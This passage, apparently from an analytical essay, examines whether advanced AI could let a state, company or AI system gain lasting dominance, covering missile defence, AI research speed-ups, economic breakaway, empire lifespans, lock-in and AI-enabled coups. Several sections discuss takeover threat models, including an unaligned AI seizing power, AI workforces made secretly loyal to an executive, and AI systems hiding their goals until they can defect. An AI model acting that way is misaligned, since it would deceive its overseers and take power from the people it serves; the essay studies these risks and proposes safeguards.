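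Current US defences are nowhere near this. Pimpale puts them at 44 interceptors that each hit 55% of the time. Firing four at each incoming warhead would cover 11 warheads and stop them all about 63% of the time, assuming independent misses. He thinks AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 interceptors in space. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study of current US plans for space-based defence, estimate that a system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars at the start. There would be further costs because the satellites fall out of orbit and need replacing. Stein and colleagues also think that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures.

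Whether a first strike could disarm every rival depends mainly on which side can add weapons more cheaply. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so an arms race would bankrupt the defender. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would reverse. In a Cold War study, the US general Glenn Kent found that an attacker could overwhelm any investment in limiting damage by spending less on a larger attack. Kent writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that this finding helped shift US policy towards secure retaliation.

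Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is fairly weak. At two American launch companies, research accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales for 21–22%. If AI did all of this work for free, the remaining production costs would still be 31–51% of the original total, making the hardware two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this drop. For example, a satellite component sold for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But much of that gap comes from spreading research and testing over few units, and building 100,000 interceptors would reduce that cost per unit even without AI.

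Winter-Levy adds that attackers can use cheap decoys and strike from unexpected directions. They can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, so a perfect missile shield would not guarantee safety.

### Command networks and AI hacking

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. The US nuclear command system includes more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. AI wouldn't help much against those. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess.

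AI systems can already find software flaws. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example and thinks similar systems could help to confuse or delay a rival's early warning, or make the rival less sure of what it has detected. But he thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack the warning systems outright. After finding a flaw, an attacker would still have to get into networks that nuclear states protect better than almost any others, remain there undetected, and disable several separate systems at once, some of which may not be digital. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real networks, because a detected test might look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of those secret systems.

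Even a completely successful hack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry letters that may contain the prime minister's instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leadership was gone. An attacker would therefore still have to destroy the weapons. Winter-Levy thinks hacking could buy time to do that, so it would help a disarming strike rather than replace one.

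Fear of such attacks may lead states to automate their own responses. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the arguments that automated retaliation strengthens deterrence when weapons arrive too quickly for leaders to respond, and that it is highly dangerous. The underlying problem, which Schelling described in *The strategy of conflict*, is that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given amount of spending, reducing one error increases the other. States that worry about losing their weapons have reason to accept more false alarms. Some may also let junior officers order a launch or have their mobile launchers drive faster, which makes accidents more likely.

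### How sure an attacker could be

The chance of success is also hard to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI capabilities, unlike planes and missiles, are difficult to count, and that governments will probably disagree about who is ahead. An attacker could overestimate its chances, and a rival could fear an ability that does not exist. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and nobody could test the claim beforehand.

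This uncertainty should deter a cautious government, but it may not deter one that expects to lose everything if it waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that an AI race has no equivalent of a second strike, because the first state to build an aligned artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system about as capable as humans across most tasks), would dominate the others. This argument assumes its conclusion, since a state that loses the race may still have its nuclear-armed submarines. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives.

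Whether a rival could still retaliate after a first strike depends partly on how long it has to respond to the attacker's new capabilities. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states generally take a very long time to modify the systems that strategic defence depends on. A rival would probably notice thousands of new interceptors or sensors being placed across an ocean, and could start on countermeasures during construction. It might not notice if AI suddenly became much better at interpreting data the other side already collects.

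## Whether a lead can grow faster than rivals respond

Rivals have less time to respond to AI that improves within months than to an arsenal that takes years to build. The value of a lead in AI depends on its length and on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every d months and a follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
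|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

If a leader stays the same number of months ahead and both sides improve at a constant percentage rate, the ratio between their capabilities doesn't change. That ratio grows only if the follower falls more months behind, or if progress speeds up while the gap in months stays the same.

### From capability to power

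Capability has no natural unit, and a model that scores twice as high on a test is not twice as useful in a war. Algorithmic efficiency is easier to interpret. It rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that it triples every year. At that rate, a follower four months behind could make up the gap with 44% more computing power. The paper also cites a higher estimate of tenfold a year, at which the follower would need 115% more.

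In the earlier conflict models, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms. Under that rule, if strength rises in proportion to capability and the sides are otherwise equal, a capability ratio of 2 gives the leader a 67% chance and a ratio of 16 gives it 94%. If strength rises only with the square root of capability, the chances are 59% and 80%. A small actor needs a much larger lead. Even if strength is proportional to capability, Christiano's unaligned AI, with 1% of the world's resources, would have only a 14% chance with a ratio of 16 and would need a ratio of 99 for an even chance. That takes a lead of about 27 months if capability doubles every four months, or just under seven months if it doubles every month.

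These figures assume that better AI immediately improves everything that matters in a fight. Suppose instead that a new weapon takes two years to build. A follower four months behind in AI would have the same design long before the leader had a single weapon, and its own weapons would arrive four months after the leader's. The leader would have to win in those four months. Some obstacles may also remain however capable the AI is. For example, even a system 16 times as capable might not be able to find a submarine in deep water.

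### The length of a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the front-runner's lead with the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none is likely to get far ahead. A takeoff of months or years could go either way.

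Suppose the takeoff multiplies capability about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings, and the leader starts six months ahead. If the takeoff lasts five months, the leader finishes before the follower begins and is then about a thousand times as capable. If it lasts 20 months, capability doubles every two months and the leader is eight times as capable. If it lasts five years, the leader is twice as capable.

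Bostrom expected progress to speed up after a crossover point, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. According to a blog summary of his chapter, Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), he thought this made the leader more likely to gain a decisive advantage, even without a fast takeoff. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for a stronger view, that whoever automates AI research first may get a lead that nobody can close.

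Tom Davidson's 2023 model of the transition falls in the middle range that Bostrom considers uncertain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, AI in the model takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A six-month lead would cover a sixth of the three-year period but half of the year after it.

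### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project or AI could become able to dominate everyone else even in a slow takeoff. He put the chance of this at 30% or more, while assuming for the sake of argument that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together.

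He reasoned from history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should give the same advantage.

In Kokotajlo's model, one project can get far ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, which critics had told him it would have to do. This is because every project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Suppose 1,000 discoveries are public, the leader has 50 secret ones and each of nine rivals has 20. The leader can draw on 1,050 and each rival on only 1,020, although the rivals have 180 secret discoveries between them. If the rivals pooled their secrets, they would have 1,180. Kokotajlo thought pooling would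 be hard, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face.

Spying and leaks could also shrink the lead. Kokotajlo expected them to speed up much less than research would, because they depend on human institutions that would change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

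He later withdrew a central step of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field makes 10 discoveries a year and the leader has 30 secret ones, a lead of three years. If the field speeds up to 100 discoveries a year, those 30 are a lead of less than four months. By his historical rule, the lead needed for domination also falls, from 30 years to three, but that is 300 discoveries in both cases. The leader still has to increase its stock of secrets tenfold, and faster progress across the field does not by itself increase that stock.

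Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but the car that started three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at full speed. Public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from the wind, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks.

This therefore depends mainly on how much of the world's progress happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo guessed that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. He still expected theft to lag behind research, which would help the leader. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think this plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company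 might not need to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for instance through lobbying.

### How far ahead leaders are, and how much AI speeds them up

Current leads are months long by public measurements. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best openly available models took about three months on average to catch up with the best closed ones. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a three-month lead amounts to a 1.3-fold advantage in efficiency and a seven-month lead to a 1.9-fold advantage. These estimates cover only released models, so they miss any lead a company has in unreleased ones.

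The most detailed evidence on acceleration comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research, interviewing people and studying data on unreleased models. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. According to Știrile ProTV's Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. On that estimate, models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles in the coming year. But it warned that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the essential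 stages of training.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, which appeared about two weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help other companies, which is a small example of the hoarding in Kokotajlo's model. Without that evidence, outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

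The effect of a speed-up on a lead depends on whether rivals get it too. If only the leader moved at 1.9 times the old pace, it would gain almost 11 months on its rivals every year. If everyone sped up equally, a four-month lead would shrink to about two months, because rivals would cover the same ground in about half the time.

Other companies appear to be using AI heavily in their research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. A personal newsletter, The Random Archivist's *2027*, reports that Google's chief executive told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the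 company's training and releases. That account needs confirmation and includes no measurement of the speed-up.

The companies' most striking figures measure code output, and more code does not necessarily mean better models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code and each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of work up to 21 November, reports that AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of code submissions involved little human interaction. In one analysis it covers, checking whether changes had worked made up 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement.

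AI models have also shown limits in tests on research tasks. METR tested them on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that contest, 82 successive improvements had already made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% increase in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for an increase of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such systems to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but so far picks only the low-hanging fruit.

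### Whether AI research can accelerate by itself

People often use the term recursive self-improvement for AI that improves AI, but almost any technology helps to improve itself a little. Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model that requires

r × e × c > 1.

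The term r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. They set it at about 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. The term c links efficiency to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes c about 6.5 in the model's units. The term e is the proportional gain in research effort from each additional index point. The condition holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

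They estimate e from Anthropic's figures. Engineers there said Claude made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. That is a gain of about 9% a point, which puts the product just below 0.6. The fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, so the true value may be lower. But much of the gain may have come from the latest models. If all of it came with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% a point, enough to exceed the threshold.

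A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. In the same equations, if the values stayed constant, a product of just under 0.6 would eventually make efficiency grow a little more than twice as fast as it would from added people and computing power alone. If only one company had such a loop, it could extend its lead for as long as it kept adding staff and chips.

Bottlenecks could weaken the loop. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls by only about half, and further work on the same step barely helps. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final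 training runs. If running more experiments requires more chips, a leader has to wait for factories and power stations. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, partly because of local opposition.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of published experiments, Wen (2026) finds that some systems keep useful changes and occasionally get better at making new ones, but that nobody has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. However, two members of Cunningham's team wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they found no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

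### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country might also turn a lead in AI into dominance by growing faster, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this possibility. With ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots can do all work, however, output can buy more workers, who produce more output, and growth may itself speed up. Most economists don't expect such an acceleration, as Forethought acknowledges. Its model gives an economy that starts at size Y₀ an output at time t of

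Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is then k times the economy's current size, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, which makes k equal to 0.001, and the two sides neither trade nor copy each other:

| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share |
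|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 6% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 15% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 60% | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 600% | 98% |

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a larger bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought considers it plausible that a country could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

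Leaving world trade would be expensive, since no country makes every part of a computer chip. But if everyone's output fell to a third, the leader would keep its share and still pull ahead. Threatening to leave might be enough to get the leader favourable terms.

Copying is the more serious problem for a leader. Followers can adopt technologies without inventing them, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. They can also take machines apart and train their models on the outputs of a leader's AI. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of performance rising with computing power, helped others build similar systems. Forethought expects AI companies to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. German factories might then build the first advanced robots under instruction from American AI, and those robots would build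 more robots there. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to block copying.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubts that copying would be easy, because once AI systems do all the research, no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and the others didn't attack it or cut off its trade. This assumes that the nation's AI systems would not leak secrets, which is hard to count on if some are misaligned.

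Historical evidence gives some support to both sides. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* notes that income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, so a technology can take centuries to spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that electricity took decades to raise productivity even where people adopted it, and that physical change requires robots, factories and infrastructure that take time to build. Those delays also slow a leader trying to turn better AI into industrial power.

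Breaking away is much harder in models with less dramatic growth. A RAND simulation for 2025 to 2045 suggests that adopting AI agents could raise an economy's annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. If only the United States had that advantage for 20 years, and growth was otherwise 2% everywhere, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to about 41%. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates China and the United States together. The United States keeps its lead in output while AI mainly assists human workers, but once AI produces things independently, the number of AI agents matters more and China has considerable potential to catch up.

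Forethought thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the world, though it considers this unlikely. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion, before a rival caught up. If it began with $1 trillion of self-replicating machines and had nine months, the machines would have to double in number every month, which would multiply them 512-fold. Forethought estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after the arrival of AGI. At that rate the same growth would take more than eight years, and the rest of the world's machines would be multiplying too. The estimate's author later thought faster doubling more plausible, because the company might have a burst of software progress before it started building. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene,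 since the company could convert its factories to making weapons.

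## How long a victory would last

A state or AI system that gets far enough ahead to eliminate its rivals still has to stop them from coming back. Caro-Burnett and colleagues also solve their two-country model for victories that end. After eliminating its rival, the winner collects the whole resource R in the next round without needing arms. Its control then continues from each round to the next with probability γ, the persistence of the victory. With probability 1 − γ the loser recovers, and both countries can arm and fight again. Viewed from the round of the war, the period of uncontested control is worth

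δR/(1 − δγ),

because each further round counts for less both when the victor is impatient and when its control is fragile. At δ = 0.95, control is worth 19R if γ = 1, 6.6R if γ = 0.9 and 1.8R if γ = 0.5.

### When the loser can recover

In the earlier example, a country lives in disarmed peace and could eliminate its rival with a token force. The resource is 1 unit per round, the fight destroys half a unit, elimination takes 2 units, and δ is 0.95. Suppose that when the loser recovers, both countries go back to spending a quarter of the resource on arms in every round. Continuing to share equally is worth 10.

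| γ | Average length of control | Value of control | Total value of striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for ever | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The last column subtracts the net loss from the war and adds what the victor receives after the loser returns. Striking is better than sharing only if γ is above about 0.94, which means control lasts more than about 17 rounds on average.

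Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that sufficiently patient countries can sustain disarmed peace whenever victory is temporary (for any fixed γ below 1). The value of control is then limited however patient the victor is (at most 10R with γ = 0.9), whereas the value of sharing for ever grows without limit as δ approaches 1. A patient enough country would accept any finite cost to eliminate a rival permanently, but with γ = 0.9 no country in this example would accept a cost above 10.5R, however patient it is.

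Their condition for peace to be worth more than a victor's position is δ(2 − γ) > 1. This can be rewritten as

(1 − δ)/δ < 1 − γ.

The left side is the discount rate, the return per round that would compensate a player for waiting. The right side is the chance that the loser recovers in each round. So the players must care enough about the future for the loser's possible recovery to matter to them. At γ = 0.9, δ must be above 0.91.

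Caro-Burnett and colleagues call this condition sufficient, but it is too weak, because it is exact only if the victor gets nothing after the loser recovers. If the victor instead gets a quarter of the resource in each round after the recovery, the discount rate has to be below half the chance of recovery, so δ must be above 0.95 when γ = 0.9. The cost of striking makes peace somewhat easier to sustain than this suggests, and the result for very patient countries still holds.

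The model also has an equilibrium without lasting peace, in which countries arm and disarm as the stakes rise and fall but go to war whenever elimination becomes possible. The loser eventually recovers and the cycle begins again. Caro-Burnett and colleagues consider this closer to the historical record than one war followed by endless peace.

### The record of empires

Nobody has yet won the kind of contest people fear from advanced AI, so there is no direct evidence about γ. The lifespans of empires are probably the nearest substitute. Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires from 3000 BCE to 600 CE and found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. The gamma and log-normal distributions fit better, but he preferred the exponential because it has only one parameter and he had no tested theory to justify a more complicated choice.

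If empires' lifespans follow an exponential distribution, an old empire is as likely to collapse next year as a new one. A fixed γ implies the same. The chance that control lasts t rounds is γᵗ, and the chance that an empire with a mean life of 220 years lasts t years is e^(−t/220). A value of γ means little without the length of a round. For this empire, γ is e^(−1/220), or about 0.9955, if a round is one year, 0.956 if it is ten years, and 0.63 if it is a century.

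Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their mean lifetime was 298 years and their median 210, close to the 207 expected from an exponential distribution with that mean. A statistical test showed no significant departure from the exponential, though he notes that this doesn't prove the distribution is right. The figures also depend on what counts as one empire. In his data, Rome and Byzantium are a single state, but each Chinese dynasty is a separate one. He also found that size gives little warning of collapse, since empires that lasted less than three centuries typically stayed at their largest extent until they collapsed.

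Other evidence suggests the risk is not constant. According to Washington State University, a study of 324 premodern states led by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. If so, a constant rate overstates the danger to a new victor, whose first decades would be its safest.

Rulers last a much shorter time than the states they govern. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE also ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. A reign therefore had about a 6.7% chance of ending in any given year. The next table uses these rates to value control of a resource worth 1 a year, starting the year after a victory.

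| Yearly δ | Control for ever | Control as lasting as Arbesman's empires | Control as lasting as an emperor's reign | Sharing equally for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 68 | 13 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 180 | 15 | 500 |

A government with a δ of 0.95 loses only about 8% of the value of victory if its control is as likely to end as an empire's, so knowing that all empires fall would hardly restrain it. Only an extremely patient actor, like the one in the last row, would prefer sharing to an empire of ordinary length. A misaligned AI system with plans for the distant future could be that patient, but it would also have the strongest reason to make its control last longer than any empire has.

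The last column also assumes that peace never breaks down. If peace had a 1% chance of collapsing each year and leaving both sides with nothing, sharing at δ = 0.999 would be worth about 45, a quarter of the empire's value. A temporary victory is therefore worse than sharing only if peace would outlast it.

The fall of an empire also does not necessarily restore a rival it eliminated. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BCE, and Carthage did not return as a power when Rome fell. If machines kill a human population with an engineered plague, γ is effectively 1, even if the machines break down ten years later. The figures for empires are most relevant to losers who survive under the victor's rule.

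### How rulers have lost power

Many rulers lose power by dying. Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire after his death in 323 BCE. Even a ruler who arranges the succession cannot control what the successor does. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as Spain's head of state, but after Franco died in 1975, the new king helped turn the country into a democracy.

Other rulers lose the support of the people who carry out their orders. The coup that Soviet hardliners attempted in August 1991 failed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Outside rivals ended the Third Reich after 12 years. A ruling group or its subjects can also stop believing in the system.

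If these causes act independently and each is fairly rare, their yearly chances roughly add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 3% yearly chance of death, a 2% chance that subordinates defect, a 1.5% chance of defeat by outsiders and a 0.2% chance of losing power in some other way. The total is 6.7%, the same as for a Chinese emperor, which gives an average reign of about 15 years. Removing death and defection would lengthen the average to about 59 years, and removing outside rivals as well would lengthen it to 500. Technology that removed only one or two of these causes would not make a victory permanent, because the largest remaining cause would still limit how long it lasted.

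### What advanced AI could remove

The strongest claims concern lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to reverse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI would make it technologically feasible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of a wide range of values far into the future, and that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is a claim about what would be possible, not a forecast.

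Perfect preservation may be possible because digital information can be copied exactly and checked. Suppose a victor stores five copies of its goals in different places, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, and repairs any damaged copy at the end of each year by comparing it with the others. It loses the original only if at least three copies are damaged in the same year, which happens about once in 100,000 years. With nine copies, it would lose the original about once in 80 million years. Human institutions can't copy their values this way, because each generation has to teach them to the next. An AI system that holds power on its own behalf would have no natural death and could hand its work to exact copies, so succession might not be a problem for it.

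*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, is mainly about subordinates who defect. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them. Strikes and civil disobedience would then be much less effective, and the ruler could even do without the allies who had helped in the coup. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human, if AI by then used computing power as efficiently as the brain. Even a million copies could staff a large bureaucracy, although replacing soldiers and manual workers would also require robot bodies.

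The loyalty could also be secret. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who tells his company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until loyal systems were running an army. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

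Loyal AI would not by itself remove outside rivals. Davidson and colleagues write that if coup leaders control only one state, outside powers could prevent them from locking in their rule. They think a coup in the country leading in AI could eventually give the coup leaders control of the rest of the world, but that depends on the military and economic leads discussed above. Anyone who gained global control would have no foreign enemies, unlike every empire in Arbesman's and Ciliberti's data. Ciliberti infers from his size curves that invasions, climate crises and natural disasters are the most likely causes of the collapse of large empires. The inference is rather speculative, but if it is right, a world government would not face one of the main causes, invasion.

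MacAskill's paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) addresses the objection that, over long enough periods, the effects of anything people do now will "wash out". According to his summary of the paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, several developments that could prevent this are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes. They include institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and the ability of people to modify themselves in lasting ways. He isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to influence.

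### What could still end it

Perfect storage would preserve any mistake the victor made when writing down the goals. Every copy would contain the mistake, so comparing copies would never reveal it. A shared fault would also shorten the average lifetime calculated above. If all nine copies ran on software with a 0.1% yearly chance of failing everywhere at once, they would last about 1,000 years on average instead of 80 million.

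An AI system told to carry out its founder's wishes will also have to interpret them when changing circumstances raise questions the founder never considered. Two copies with different experiences may answer these questions differently, each believing itself loyal, and if both control weapons, they could start the contest again. The victor could prevent this by regularly resetting every copy to its original state, but the copies would then lose what they had learned and might cope badly with new problems. Copies of one model may also not care about each other's success, as Barnett argued about takeovers, and if each wants power for itself, their identical goals make them rivals.

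New technology could help survivors of the losing side regain power. A victor might reduce this danger by forbidding research, and without rivals it could tolerate the lost growth. But it would have to recognise dangerous research in advance and watch everyone capable of it. If someone hostile had a 0.1% chance each year of obtaining an unforeseen weapon, the victor's control would last at most about 1,000 years on average. That is short compared with Finnveden and colleagues' millions of years, but far longer than a defeated coalition can plan for.

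Human rulers also face rebellion by the systems that keep them in power. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could unwittingly stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their goals. The coup might succeed until the systems took power themselves. In the invented example above, a 1% yearly chance of such a rebellion would reduce the average reign from 500 years to 83. The reign would also end suddenly, because millions of AI soldiers with the same hidden goal could all defect at once, whereas human soldiers usually desert a few at a time. Rebellion would not help the original losers, because power would pass to a new victor with even less need of human beings.

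### Turning short control into long control

The calculations so far treat γ as fixed, but a victor can try to raise it while in power. In an informal post, *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) calls the possible result "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their power only for a short time, but could use that time to find ways to secure it for longer.

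Suppose a new victor has a 5% chance of losing control in its first year. If that yearly chance never changes, the victor has about a 0.6% chance of lasting a century and is certain to fall eventually. If the victor halves the yearly chance every ten years, it has about a 36% chance of lasting a century and almost the same chance of never falling, because nearly all the danger comes in the first few decades. The history of empires offers little support for this second pattern, since none of the studies above found that empires became safer with age. AI would have to make a victor's hold more secure over time, and nobody has tested whether it can.

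Opponents would therefore have their best chance of reversing a victory in the early years after it, and preparing beforehand would improve that chance. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties and to share access to their most capable systems with several independent groups. They say these measures have to be in place by the time AI can give meaningful help with a coup, because a leader who has already gained power could remove many of them.

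AI that could make a victory last could also enforce a lasting peace. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, rivals fight because nobody can enforce an agreement to disarm, and AI systems that reliably carried out a treaty for centuries could enforce one. Davidson and colleagues mention that states could lock in treaties not to interfere with each other, although such a treaty could also protect a dictator from outside pressure. An enforced peace would make sharing more valuable, just as a victory is worth more if it lasts. But a system strong enough to punish any state that broke the treaty might also be strong enough to seize power.

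## Whether early warnings let a coalition form in time

A cautious coalition that cannot count on a rival's victory being temporary has to prevent it. If the coalition refuses to strike first, four things must happen in order. An attempt must fail or somebody must notice it under way, somebody must work out who made it, enough others must accept that the danger is real, and they must then act together before the next attempt.

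If a coalition had to complete four steps, each with an independent 80% chance of happening in time, it would complete all four only 41% of the time. Given three warnings, it would have a 79% chance of responding in time to at least one, if its responses were independent. But they may not be, because a coalition that ignores one warning because its members distrust each other will probably ignore the next for the same reason.

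An attacker that conceals a failed attempt can learn from it while its opponents learn nothing. Opponents that do detect an attempt may still not know who made it. If the evidence suggests a 70% chance that one rival was responsible and a 30% chance that another was, punishing the first carries a 30% risk of making an enemy of an innocent party and letting the attacker go free.

Even if everyone knows who the attacker is, each member may wait for another to bear the cost of stopping it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that stopping the attacker is worth b to each of n members, and that any one of them can do it alone at a cost of c. A member that acts gets b − c. A member that waits gets b unless all the others wait too. If all the members behave alike, acting and waiting are equally attractive when

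c = bqⁿ⁻¹,

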